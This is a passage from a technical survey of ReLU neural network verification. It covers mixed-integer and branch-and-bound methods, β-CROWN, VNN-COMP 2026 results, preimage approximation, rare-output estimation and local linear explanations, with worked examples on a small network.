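The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

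Verification took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. Researchers still use these questions as a benchmark. There are 186 of them, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each. At VNN-COMP 2026, three programs answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

### One 0/1 variable for each unstable unit

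Another approach is to leave the choice of pattern to general optimisation software. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, the constraints are

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

For h1 in the example network, where l = −2 and u = 2, the last two become

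h1 ≤ 2a

h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second of these gives h1 ≤ z1, and since h1 ≥ z1, h1 = z1. If a = 0, the first gives h1 ≤ 0, so h1 = 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable units need no such variable because a single linear equation describes them.

A mixed-integer program has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Solvers usually start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The largest h1 is allowed when a = (z1 + 2)/4, which makes the two limits equal and gives h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1. This is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, so the solver's first step gives the same bounds as the triangles. The solver then fixes some of the whole-number variables at 0 or 1 and solves the program again.

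A wider range for z gives a looser bound on h. If z1 could lie anywhere between −100 and 100, the same calculation would give h1 ≤ z1/2 + 50. Tjeng and colleagues therefore tightened the ranges before starting the solver. This let them verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, and they were the first to calculate the exact robustness of a digit classifier for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A counterexample existed for 4.38% of the test images.

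### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines case distinctions with the fast bounds from the previous section. It works as follows:

1. Make a list of open cases. At first it contains one case, in which no unit is fixed.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a bound for it.
3. If the bound proves the property for this case, close the case.
4. If not, run the real network on the input where the bound is worst. If the property fails there, stop and return this counterexample.
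5. Otherwise choose an unstable unit, and add two new cases to the list, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
6. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, the property is true.

The procedure must end, because fixing every unstable unit leaves an ordinary linear program that decides the case exactly.

To prove s ≤ 2.5 in the example network, we start with the bound s ≤ x1 + 2 from the two triangles. It reaches 3 at x1 = 1. The real value of s there is 2 for every x2, so we have no counterexample and have to split. The whole proof takes five bounds:

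| Case | Upper bound on s | Its largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unit fixed | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on unit 1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | split on unit 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 | close |

In the second row, h1 is zero, and only h2 still has a triangle. In the third row, h1 equals z1, and the triangle for h2 is still too loose. The last two rows contain no triangles, so their formulas are exact.

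The three closed cases cover the whole square, whereas checking every pattern takes four. We save one check because the case z1 ≤ 0 closes before we fix unit 2. The savings are much greater in larger networks. Closing a case after fixing 10 of 300 unstable units eliminates 2^290 patterns.

If the property had been s ≤ 1.5, step 4 would have ended the search immediately, because s is 2 at the first input tested.

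A verifier can also split the input set, for example into x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel makes little difference, and halving all of them creates far too many cases. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on units.

The cases form a tree, with the original question at the root. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured such trees for five image classifiers and reported sizes from 163 to 2,535 cases. They also found that the bound improved at every split on at least 97% of the paths from the root to a closed case for four of the networks, and on 72% for the fifth. A split can fail to improve the bound because the verifier readjusts the slopes of the lower lines for each case and may end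 up with worse ones.

Ren and colleagues use this regularity to skip cases. Their method fixes several units at once, in steps of increasing size, until the bound is good enough. It then searches backwards for the first case on the path that could have been closed. A second version estimates this point from how fast the bound has improved so far. In tests on 500 questions, the method reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

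### Putting the splits into the bounds

Backward substitution does not fully use a split. In the case z1 ≥ 0, replacing h1 with z1 and h2 with its lower line h2 ≥ 0 gives the lower bound s ≥ x1 + x2, which falls to −2 at the input (−1, −1). But z1 is −2 at that input, so the input does not belong to this case. Before the split, the lower lines with slope 0 gave s ≥ 0, so the split has made the bound worse.

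A linear program would include z1 ≥ 0 as a constraint, but solving one for every case takes too long. β-CROWN, an extension of α-CROWN from 2021, puts the constraint into the formula instead. Since z1 is never negative in this case, subtracting a multiple β·z1 with β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays valid:

s ≥ z1 − β·z1 = (1 − β)(x1 + x2)

For β between 0 and 1, the smallest value over the square is −2(1 − β). With β = 0 this is the old bound of −2, and with β = 1 it is 0, which is exact.

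Each fixed unit contributes one such term, with the sign that keeps the bound valid. Gradient descent then adjusts the multipliers β and the slopes α together. As in α-CROWN, it can stop at any time. The best choice of β and α gives the same bound as the triangle linear program for that case, if both methods use the same pre-activation ranges. The calculation consists mostly of matrix products, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

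### Choosing the unit to split

Splitting on a unit removes the error of its relaxation. A good choice of unit can close both new cases, while a bad one leaves two cases as hard as the original. The obvious rule, choosing the unit whose pre-activation has the widest range, can fail because a wider range does not always give a looser relaxation, as with the ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4] in the previous section. Li and colleagues suppose that z is 8 for the first of these units and 0 for the second at the input where the bound is worst. The triangle then overestimates the first output by 1 and the second by 2. If both units have the same weight in the output, splitting on the second removes twice as much error.

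Their method scores each unit by multiplying the error of its upper line at this worst input by the size of the unit's coefficient in the bound. It ignores errors in lower lines because the verifier can already reduce them by changing the slope α. It cannot do the same for the upper line, which l and u determine. In the example network, the bound for the case z1 ≥ 0 is worst at (1, 1). There z2 = 0, so h2 is 0, but its upper line gives 1. This error accounts for the whole difference between the bound of 3 and the true value of 2.

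Li and colleagues compared this score with two established methods. BaBSR uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help. FSB computes trial bounds for several promising splits, which takes longer but usually gives better choices. The table shows the average number of branches per question, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
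| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

A few very hard questions dominate these averages. The median was at most 52 branches for every method and network. On the Wide network, the new score needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the questions, yet its average was much higher.

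The coefficients have to come from the relaxation. When Li and colleagues used the gradient of the real network instead, the average number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to more than 310,000. They attribute this partly to the fact that a unit that is inactive at the chosen input has zero gradient there, even if its relaxation causes much of the error.

### Cuts and learned conflicts

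What a verifier learns in one case can help it in others. In the example network, unit 3 can be active only if unit 1 or unit 2 is, because otherwise z3 = −1. With a 0/1 variable for each unit, we can write this as

a3 ≤ a1 + a2

An extra constraint of this kind is called a cut. It excludes no real input, but it tightens the relaxation, in which the variables may be fractions.

A closed case automatically gives a cut. If a verifier has proved that no counterexample has unit 5 active and unit 8 inactive, every counterexample satisfies a5 ≤ a8, and the verifier can use this constraint in the remaining cases. α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on the methods above, includes GCP-CROWN, which adds general cuts to the bound calculation, and BICCOS, which derives cuts from closed cases.

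The same facts can be stored as logical clauses. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call an impossible combination of unit states a conflict. In the example network, "1 inactive, 2 inactive, 3 active" is a conflict. Once a verifier has fixed units 1 and 2 as inactive, a SAT solver, which is a program for logical formulas, can deduce that unit 3 is inactive too. If the fixed states already contain a whole conflict, the verifier can rule out that case.

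Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts from one question in later ones. For example, finding the largest ε for which a classifier is robust at an image requires answering the same question for many values of ε. If a combination of states allows no counterexample for changes of up to 0.1, it allows none for changes of up to 0.05, because the larger set of inputs contains the smaller one. The reverse is not true, so conflicts carry over only to questions that are at least as restrictive. The researchers added this method to the verifier Marabou, and it made verification up to 1.9 times faster in tests on three kinds of task.

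### Why unstable units determine the cost

A stable unit needs no split and no 0/1 variable. With n unstable units there are at most 2^n cases, however large the network is. The number of unstable units depends on the input set as well as on the network. Around the input (0.2, −0.5), suppose each input of the example network can change by up to 0.1:

- z1 lies in [−0.5, −0.1], so unit 1 is inactive
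- z2 lies in [0.5, 0.9], so unit 2 is active
- z3 lies in [−0.5, −0.1], so unit 3 is inactive

The network is then y = x1 − x2 and needs no splits. If the inputs can change by up to 0.2, z1 and z3 can both reach 0.1, so two of the three units are unstable. Robustness questions get harder as the allowed change ε grows because more units can become unstable.

Two networks can compute the same function with different numbers of unstable units. If z always lies between 1 and 3, for example, ReLU(z) is just z. But we can also write it as

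2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

which has two unstable units. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, deliberately makes stable units unstable in this sense, without changing the network's function, to produce harder test questions.

Training can also reduce the number of unstable units. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty of −tanh(1 + l·u) for each unit to the training error. The product l·u is negative only for unstable units, so the penalty pushes l and u towards the same sign. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the speedup from making most weights zero.

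Certified training also helps, because it favours units that stay inactive for every allowed change, but some questions remain hard. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers from certified training, with 10,000 questions for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall, and on 14.3% for one network. That network had a lower certified accuracy than a narrower version of it (60.28% against 66.04%), but the undecided questions could account for the difference, so we do not know which of the two is more robust.

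### What verifiers can decide in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The organisers run all verifiers on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and failing to answer scores zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each set of questions gets 100.

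In 2026, thirteen programs competed, and the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The comparison with the previous year uses results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). That year there were seven programs and 16 sets with 2,699 questions. The table lists the six highest-ranked programs of 2026.

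| Program | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Solved 2026 | Incorrect 2026 | Solved 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 | 95.4% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 | did not compete |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 | 77.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 | 90.3% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 0 | 40.8% |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 52.7% | 1 | 69.4% |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best programs again combine branch and bound with linear bounds on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which came second, was new. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

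The winner's share fell because the main track became harder. On the 16 sets used in both years, α,β-CROWN solved 96.5% of the questions in 2026, slightly more than the year before, but it solved 82.7% on the eight sets new to the track.

SuperSimple is an intentionally basic program that shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples with PGD, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits. It solved 46% of all questions. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on some of the sets.

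| Questions | Parameters per network | Number | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 76.2% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 49.5% | 100% |
| Output of Relusplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 120 | 43.3% | 100% |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Small colour photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 16.5% | 80.0% |
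| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 17.5% | 88.5% |

The two sets of photographs make the difference look larger than it is, because the people who compiled them removed questions that CROWN could solve alone. The malware questions hardly need splitting.

The number of parameters in a network poorly predicts how hard a question about it is. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions about the largest network in the competition, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But some of those questions allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most units stable. α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of the questions about the two vision transformers, which had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers contain other nonlinear operations besides ReLU, and the questions about them left out any that simple bounds could solve. All these networks are far smaller than current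 language models.

A verifier's answer that a property is true also needs some caution, because the competition's organisers cannot check it directly. They count it as correct unless another program finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer questions, a program called ACT reported that all 200 properties were true and received the top score. The questions had been chosen so that most have no counterexample that an attack can find, so the competition was unlikely to expose an error. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that are hard for attacks to find. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result came from this set, as did eight incorrect results from NeuralSAT.

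### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A unit that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in this order therefore gets z = 0 and is inactive. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets z = 1 and is active. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

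A proof about real numbers therefore does not strictly apply to the network that actually runs. The difference matters most when a property holds only narrowly. In the example network, s never exceeds 2, so rounding errors are too small to violate s ≤ 2.5. But y equals 1 on almost a third of the square, and a tiny rounding error there could violate y ≤ 1. The verifier's calculations can have rounding errors too. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for them when it runs on an ordinary processor.

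In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed the required output by at most 10^−6. NNV had reported that 190 of 200 properties of the photograph classifiers were true. None of these answers counted as incorrect without the tolerance, and NNV had the top score for these classifiers. When the tolerance was applied, 19 of the answers counted as incorrect and NNV's score fell to zero.

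But a tolerance changes the property being checked. The property y ≤ 1 is true in exact arithmetic, but if an output within 0.0001 of a violation counted as a violation, any input with y = 1 would be a counterexample. Two verifiers could then give opposite answers and both be right under the rules.

Stricter rules for 2026 require the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and can prove another program's answer wrong. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10^−4 is allowed, the program that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other programs.

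These rules make the results reproducible, but the reference output is itself rounded, so for inputs very close to the boundary of a property, the verdict still depends on how the software carries out the calculation. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues also want to require verifiers that report a property as true to produce a proof that another program can check.

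## Finding which inputs produce a given output

A verifier can stop at the first input that violates a property, but often we want all such inputs, for example every position from which a controller would steer an aircraft into an obstacle. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. A property is true exactly when the preimage of the forbidden outputs contains no allowed input. Otherwise, the shape and size of the preimage show where the property fails and how often.

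### Why a preimage is a union of polytopes

Suppose linear inequalities define the output set. Within an activation region, the output is an affine function of the input, so substituting its formula turns them into linear inequalities on the input. In region 100 of the example network, for instance, y ≥ 0.5 becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5. These inequalities and those of the region together define a polytope, which may be empty. The preimage is the union of these polytopes over all regions.

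Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, write this step with matrices. If y = Cx + d on a region and the output set is Ay ≤ b, the preimage within that region is the set of points where ACx ≤ b − Ad. They also use this method to find which states lead to a given set after T time steps. If a ReLU network computes a system's next state, T copies of it joined end to end compute the state T steps later, and the combined network is also a ReLU network.

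The preimage of y = 1 in the example network consists of the regions 111, 101 and 011. Their areas are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, for a total of 1.25, or 31.25% of the square. The other four regions contribute at most points on their edges, which have no area.

### Walking from region to region

To compute a preimage this way we need a list of the regions. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, find them by crossing one face at a time. For a network with one hidden layer, the method is:

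1. Pick an input, compute its activation pattern and put the pattern on a list.
2. Take the next pattern from the list and reverse the inequality of one unit, leaving the others as they are.
3. Check with a linear program whether any allowed input satisfies the new inequalities. If so, there is a region on the other side of that face. Add its pattern to the list unless it is already there.
4. Do the same for every other unit, then return to step 2 until no patterns are left.

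In a deeper network, reversing a first-layer inequality also changes the formulas of the later units. Xu and colleagues therefore visit each first-layer region and, within it, each piece created by the second layer, continuing this way through the remaining layers. They prove that this method reaches every region.

In the example network, we can start at (0.2, −0.5), where the first layer has the pattern 01. Inside this quarter, z3 can have either sign, which gives the regions 010 and 011. Reversing unit 1 leads to the quarter 11, reversing unit 2 leads to 00, and reversing unit 2 from 11 leads to 10. We check unit 3 the same way in each new quarter. The walk takes seven linear programs, of which six find a new region and one shows that 001 is impossible.

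We can also solve other problems in each region. Xu and colleagues look for the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction. Once they have found one change that does this, they can ignore all regions farther from the original input than the changed input is. In the example, the closest input to (0.2, −0.5) with y = 1 is (0.35, −0.65).

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, propose a similar search to explain why a network did not give a different answer. They look for the region that gives the other answer with the fewest units switched. This region may not be close to the input. From (−0.9, −0.95), a region with y = 1 is one switch away, but its nearest point, (0, −1), is 0.9 away. They report no experiments, and in the worst case the search has to try every pattern.

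### How many regions a computer can list

The walk takes time for every region, so how long it takes depends on how many regions lie in the part of the input space we care about. Xu and colleagues trained a network with 20 units on two inputs and found 91 regions in a square, but only eight in a small box inside it. They first discarded every unit whose boundary misses the box.

The largest lists come from *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026). Its program, also called Hyperlyve, explores the first-layer regions in parallel, because the pieces inside one do not depend on those inside another. It computes all the faces and corners of a region together instead of testing every unit. It also looks for the largest ball that fits in each new region and rejects the region if the radius is practically zero. This check matters when many boundaries meet at one point, because some patterns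 are then possible only at that point.

The table compares its running times, in seconds on a 64-core processor, with those of RPM and of Relucent, a program by Gaines and Bi. All three had a one-hour limit.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (control) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
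| TaxiNet (control) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Rejoin (control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

Yarbrough and colleagues describe their program as over 150 times faster than its competitors. On the ACAS Xu network, it was over 150 times faster than Relucent but 44 times faster than RPM. On LunarLander, RPM was slightly faster than their program.

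Yarbrough and colleagues built the program to prove that a system, such as a robot arm with its controller, always returns to its resting state. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. They train a ReLU network to be such a function, so the preimage of all values at or below zero must be the resting state alone. An affine function on a bounded polytope is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners of every region is enough. The network's gradient is constant on each region, which also makes it easier to check that the function decreases.

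For an arm with two joints, the Lyapunov network had three layers of 14 units and 3,010 regions. Hyperlyve proved both conditions outside a tiny box around the resting state in 143 seconds. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck treated the question as a single problem and did not finish within an hour. The difference was small on easier systems, and Vibecheck was faster on one of them. Hyperlyve also finds a counterexample in every region that has one, and the next round of training can use them all. All these systems have at most ten inputs.

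### Inner and outer approximations

For larger networks, linear bounds can approximate a preimage without listing its regions. An inner approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, and an outer approximation contains every input in the preimage. A lower bound on the output gives an inner approximation, because wherever the bound meets the condition, the output does too. An upper bound gives an outer approximation.

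In the example network, y = 1 exactly when s ≥ 1, so we can work with bounds on s. Lower lines with slope 1 for units 1 and 2 give s ≥ 2x1. Every input with x1 ≥ 0.5 is therefore in the preimage, and these inputs cover 80% of it. Slope 0 gave the better lower limit on s over the whole square, but its bound, s ≥ 0, doesn't show that any input is in the preimage. The upper bound s ≤ x1 + 2 rules out no inputs, because x1 + 2 is at least 1 everywhere in the square.

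Splitting improves both approximations. If we treat z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0 separately, the inner approximation covers 90% of the preimage, and the area of the outer one falls from 4 to 2.67. Splitting on unit 2 as well makes both exact.

Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, automated this for inner approximations and noted that swapping the lower bounds for upper ones gives outer approximations. Their later program, *PREMAP* (2024), computes both. If several inequalities define the output set, it computes a bound for each, which together define the polytope. It then repeatedly splits the part of the input set where the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume. It uses gradient descent to choose the slopes so that an inner approximation covers as many sampled points of the preimage as possible.

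*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the program to convolutional networks. One application is to attacks that replace a small patch of an image, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. An inner approximation gives a share of all possible patches that certainly do not fool the classifier, whereas a verifier determines only whether some patch does. The new version stops when it covers an estimated 90% of the preimage, or after ten minutes. It was at least ten times faster than the original on control tasks, and finished about three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems in the time allowed.

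### Using the output condition to tighten earlier bounds

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes limits on how far the preimage can extend in several directions. Each limit defines a half-space, and the intersection of these half-spaces is an outer approximation, meaning that it contains the whole preimage.

Suppose we want a lower bound on x1 for all inputs of the example network with s ≥ 1.5. For these inputs 1.5 − s is never positive, so for every γ ≥ 0

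x1 ≥ x1 + γ(1.5 − s)

β-CROWN uses the same technique for splits, but here it is applied to a condition on the output. With s ≤ x1 + 2 and γ = 1, it gives x1 ≥ −0.5. The ranges of z1 and z2 then shrink from [−2, 2] to [−1.5, 2], which tightens their triangles, and repeating the calculation gives x1 ≥ −0.19. Two more rounds raise the bound to 0.01 and then 0.13. With further rounds, the bound approaches 1/3, which is below the true minimum of 0.5.

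A condition on the output also restricts the earlier layers, so one pass from front to back is not enough, and Kotha and colleagues make repeated passes through the network. In one of their experiments, the repeated passes reduced the volume of the approximation by a factor of about 10,000.

That experiment used a simple controlled system with two state variables and an obstacle to avoid, and the task was to find all states that lead to the obstacle in ten steps. The newer method took 17.9 seconds to compute an outer approximation with 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method, took 42.9 seconds, and its approximation had 4,021 times the true volume. Both ratios are estimates from a million samples.

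A preimage need not be convex, so a single intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex, may not match it exactly. In the example, the smallest convex set that contains the preimage of y = 1 is the right half of the square, which is 1.6 times as large as the preimage. Kotha and colleagues had the same problem with a network that detects unfamiliar inputs, where their approximation had 4.39 times the true volume. Solving the optimisation problems exactly took 26 minutes and still gave 1.47 times the true volume. Splitting the input space into four parts reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

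The output condition also helps to prove ordinary properties, since the verifier can restrict its bounds to inputs that violate the property. If no such input remains, the property is true. With this restriction, α,β-CROWN proved 54 of 116 harder properties of an object detector with 167,000 units within five minutes, up from 48 without it.

### Why exact volumes are hard to compute

The polytopes in an inner approximation are guaranteed to contain only inputs that produce the given output, but their computed volumes are usually not guaranteed to be correct. Björklund and colleagues estimate volumes from samples and give confidence intervals, although they call their quantitative guarantees exact. With 2,000 samples per part, the intervals were less than 1% wide for most tasks.

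Computing the preimage's volume exactly is harder than finding a counterexample, because the volume depends on every region that contributes to the preimage. One activation pattern is enough to prove that a counterexample exists, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that a claimed volume is correct.

The 3-SAT network from the previous section makes the difference precise. Before the network computes the clauses, two ReLUs per input can replace each input p with a steep step from 0 to 1 around p = 1/2. Almost every point of the input cube then stands for one list of true and false values, and each list occupies almost the same share of the cube. With n variables, the share of inputs that violate no clause is nearly the number of solutions divided by 2^n. If the steps are steep enough, the exact number of solutions can be calculated from the exact volume of these inputs. Counting solutions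 is believed to be much harder than finding one. When every clause has only two terms, a fast algorithm can find a solution, but no fast algorithm for counting solutions is known.

Computing exact volumes remains hard even after the regions are listed. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that it is #P-hard for a single polytope given by its inequalities when the dimension is not fixed.

An estimate is much easier to get. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimated share for y = 1 in the example has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, and a share of 31.25% in a million dimensions would have the same standard error. But an estimate gives no certainty, and it is of little use for an output that occurs once in a billion inputs.

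### Passing averages through a ReLU

Instead of sampling, we can try to calculate how a random input spreads through the network. Suppose a pre-activation z is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then the mean of ReLU(z) is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is the function used in GELU, and φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. The mean of the square of ReLU(z) is

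(μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ)

Now let x1 and x2 in the example network be independent standard normal variables, no longer confined to the square. Then z1 and z2 are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so h1 and h2 each have mean 1/√π. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even if the variables are dependent, so the mean of s is exactly 2/√π, or about 1.128.

The next layer needs an approximation because s is not normally distributed, being exactly zero for a quarter of all inputs. Moment propagation computes the mean and variance of each pre-activation, treats the pre-activation as normal anyway and applies the formulas again. In the example, z1 and z2 happen to be independent, so the variance of s is 2 − 2/π, or 1.363. This gives z3 a mean of 0.128 and a standard deviation of 1.168, and the resulting means are 0.533 for h3 and 0.596 for y.

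The example is small enough to compare these results with the true values.

| Quantity | Treating s as normal | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of y | 0.596 | 0.602 |
| Probability that y = 1 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| Probability that s exceeds 6 | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 740 |

The estimated mean is off by only 1%, but the estimated probability of a very large s is too low by a factor of about 90. When units 1 and 2 are both active, s equals 2x1, which varies more than the overall variance suggests. Nearly all inputs with s above 6 activate both units. A mean and a variance cannot show that one group of regions produces almost all the extreme values.

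### Estimating rare outputs

Importance sampling works well here. We draw x1 from a normal distribution with mean 3 instead of 0, so that about half the samples have s above 6, and multiply each sample's contribution by e^(4.5 − 3x1) to correct for the change. A few hundred samples then give a reasonable estimate. But we have to know where in the input space to sample. If the output also occurs in a distant region, the samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low, with no sign that anything is wrong.

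Another way is to reach the rare set in stages. The probability of a small set inside a larger one is the larger set's probability times the share of it that the small set occupies. Twenty stages that each keep half the inputs lead to a set with a probability of about one in a million, and each share is easy to estimate. Webb and colleagues used this method in 2018 to estimate how often random changes to an input make a classifier fail. Björklund and colleagues multiply shares in the same way each time they split on a unit. To draw new samples inside a small polytope, they start from a point in it, choose a random direction, and move to a random point on the part of that line inside the polytope.

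In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated how often random inputs make a small transformer language model choose a particular unlikely word or word fragment as its top prediction. They compared importance sampling with methods that don't require finding an input that produces the rare output. These methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculate the rare output's probability from that distribution.

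Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Neither gives a guaranteed bound on the probability. The fitted distribution can be wrong in the range that matters, as the normal curve for s is. Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, which may be impossible if a network misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password. Wu and Hilton argue that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new methods.

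## Explaining one output by its local linear formula

A bank that scores loan applications with a network may have to explain to an applicant why the score was low. ReLU networks seem to make this easy:

1. Within the activation region that contains the input, the network is an affine function.
2. We can understand an affine function from its coefficients, since each one gives the change in the output per unit of change in one input.
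3. So the coefficients explain the output.

The first premise is a theorem, and the masked-matrix formula gives the coefficients. The difficulties are in the second premise and the inference to the conclusion.

At the input (0.3, 0.1), the example network has the pattern 110 and the formula y = 2x1, so its gradient is (2, 0). Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for x1 and 0 × 0.1 = 0 for x2, which add up to the output, 0.6. This method is called gradient times input, and the numbers it assigns to the inputs are called attributions. The nearest boundary, x1 = x2, is about 0.14 away, so the formula stays exact for any input change smaller than that.

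### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues turned this argument into a method called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018). For a given input, OpenBox computes the local formula and the inequalities that define the region, and removes any inequality that follows from the others. For a classifier, each class has its own coefficients. OpenBox stores the result for each pattern, so inputs in the same region get the same explanation.

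Chu and colleagues compared this approach with LIME, a 2016 method that works for any model. LIME runs the model on random variations of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. They tested both methods on small grey images of clothing, using one network that distinguished ankle boots from bags and another that distinguished coats from pullovers. Each network had only ten hidden units. Because LIME was slow, they compared the methods on only 600 test images for each task.

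OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly, as the mathematics guarantees. LIME's fitted models did not, and they were far off on coats and pullovers. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation as for the most similar other image, while LIME's explanations of such pairs agreed less. A third test was more informative because the mathematics did not guarantee its result. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. On average, it changed more when they chose the pixels using OpenBox's coefficients than when they used LIME's.

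OpenBox had an advantage over LIME because it had access to the weights, whereas LIME uses only the outputs. The networks were also close to linear. In one version of the coat and pullover network, a single region contained over 98% of the 8,000 training images. That region's formula classified 89.4% of these correctly, which is at least about 88% of the whole training set. Logistic regression, the linear classifier that Chu and colleagues trained for comparison, reached only 84.7%. A better linear classifier could have come close to the network, so the test shows little about networks that rely on many regions.

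### Outputs that have stopped responding

At (0.8, 0.1), all three units of the example network are active and y = 1, its maximum. The gradient is (0, 0), so gradient times input assigns zero to both inputs. The whole output comes from the constant term, which is due to the bias of −1 in z3. The gradient is also zero at (−0.5, 0), where y = 0, so the coefficients do not distinguish the largest output from the smallest.

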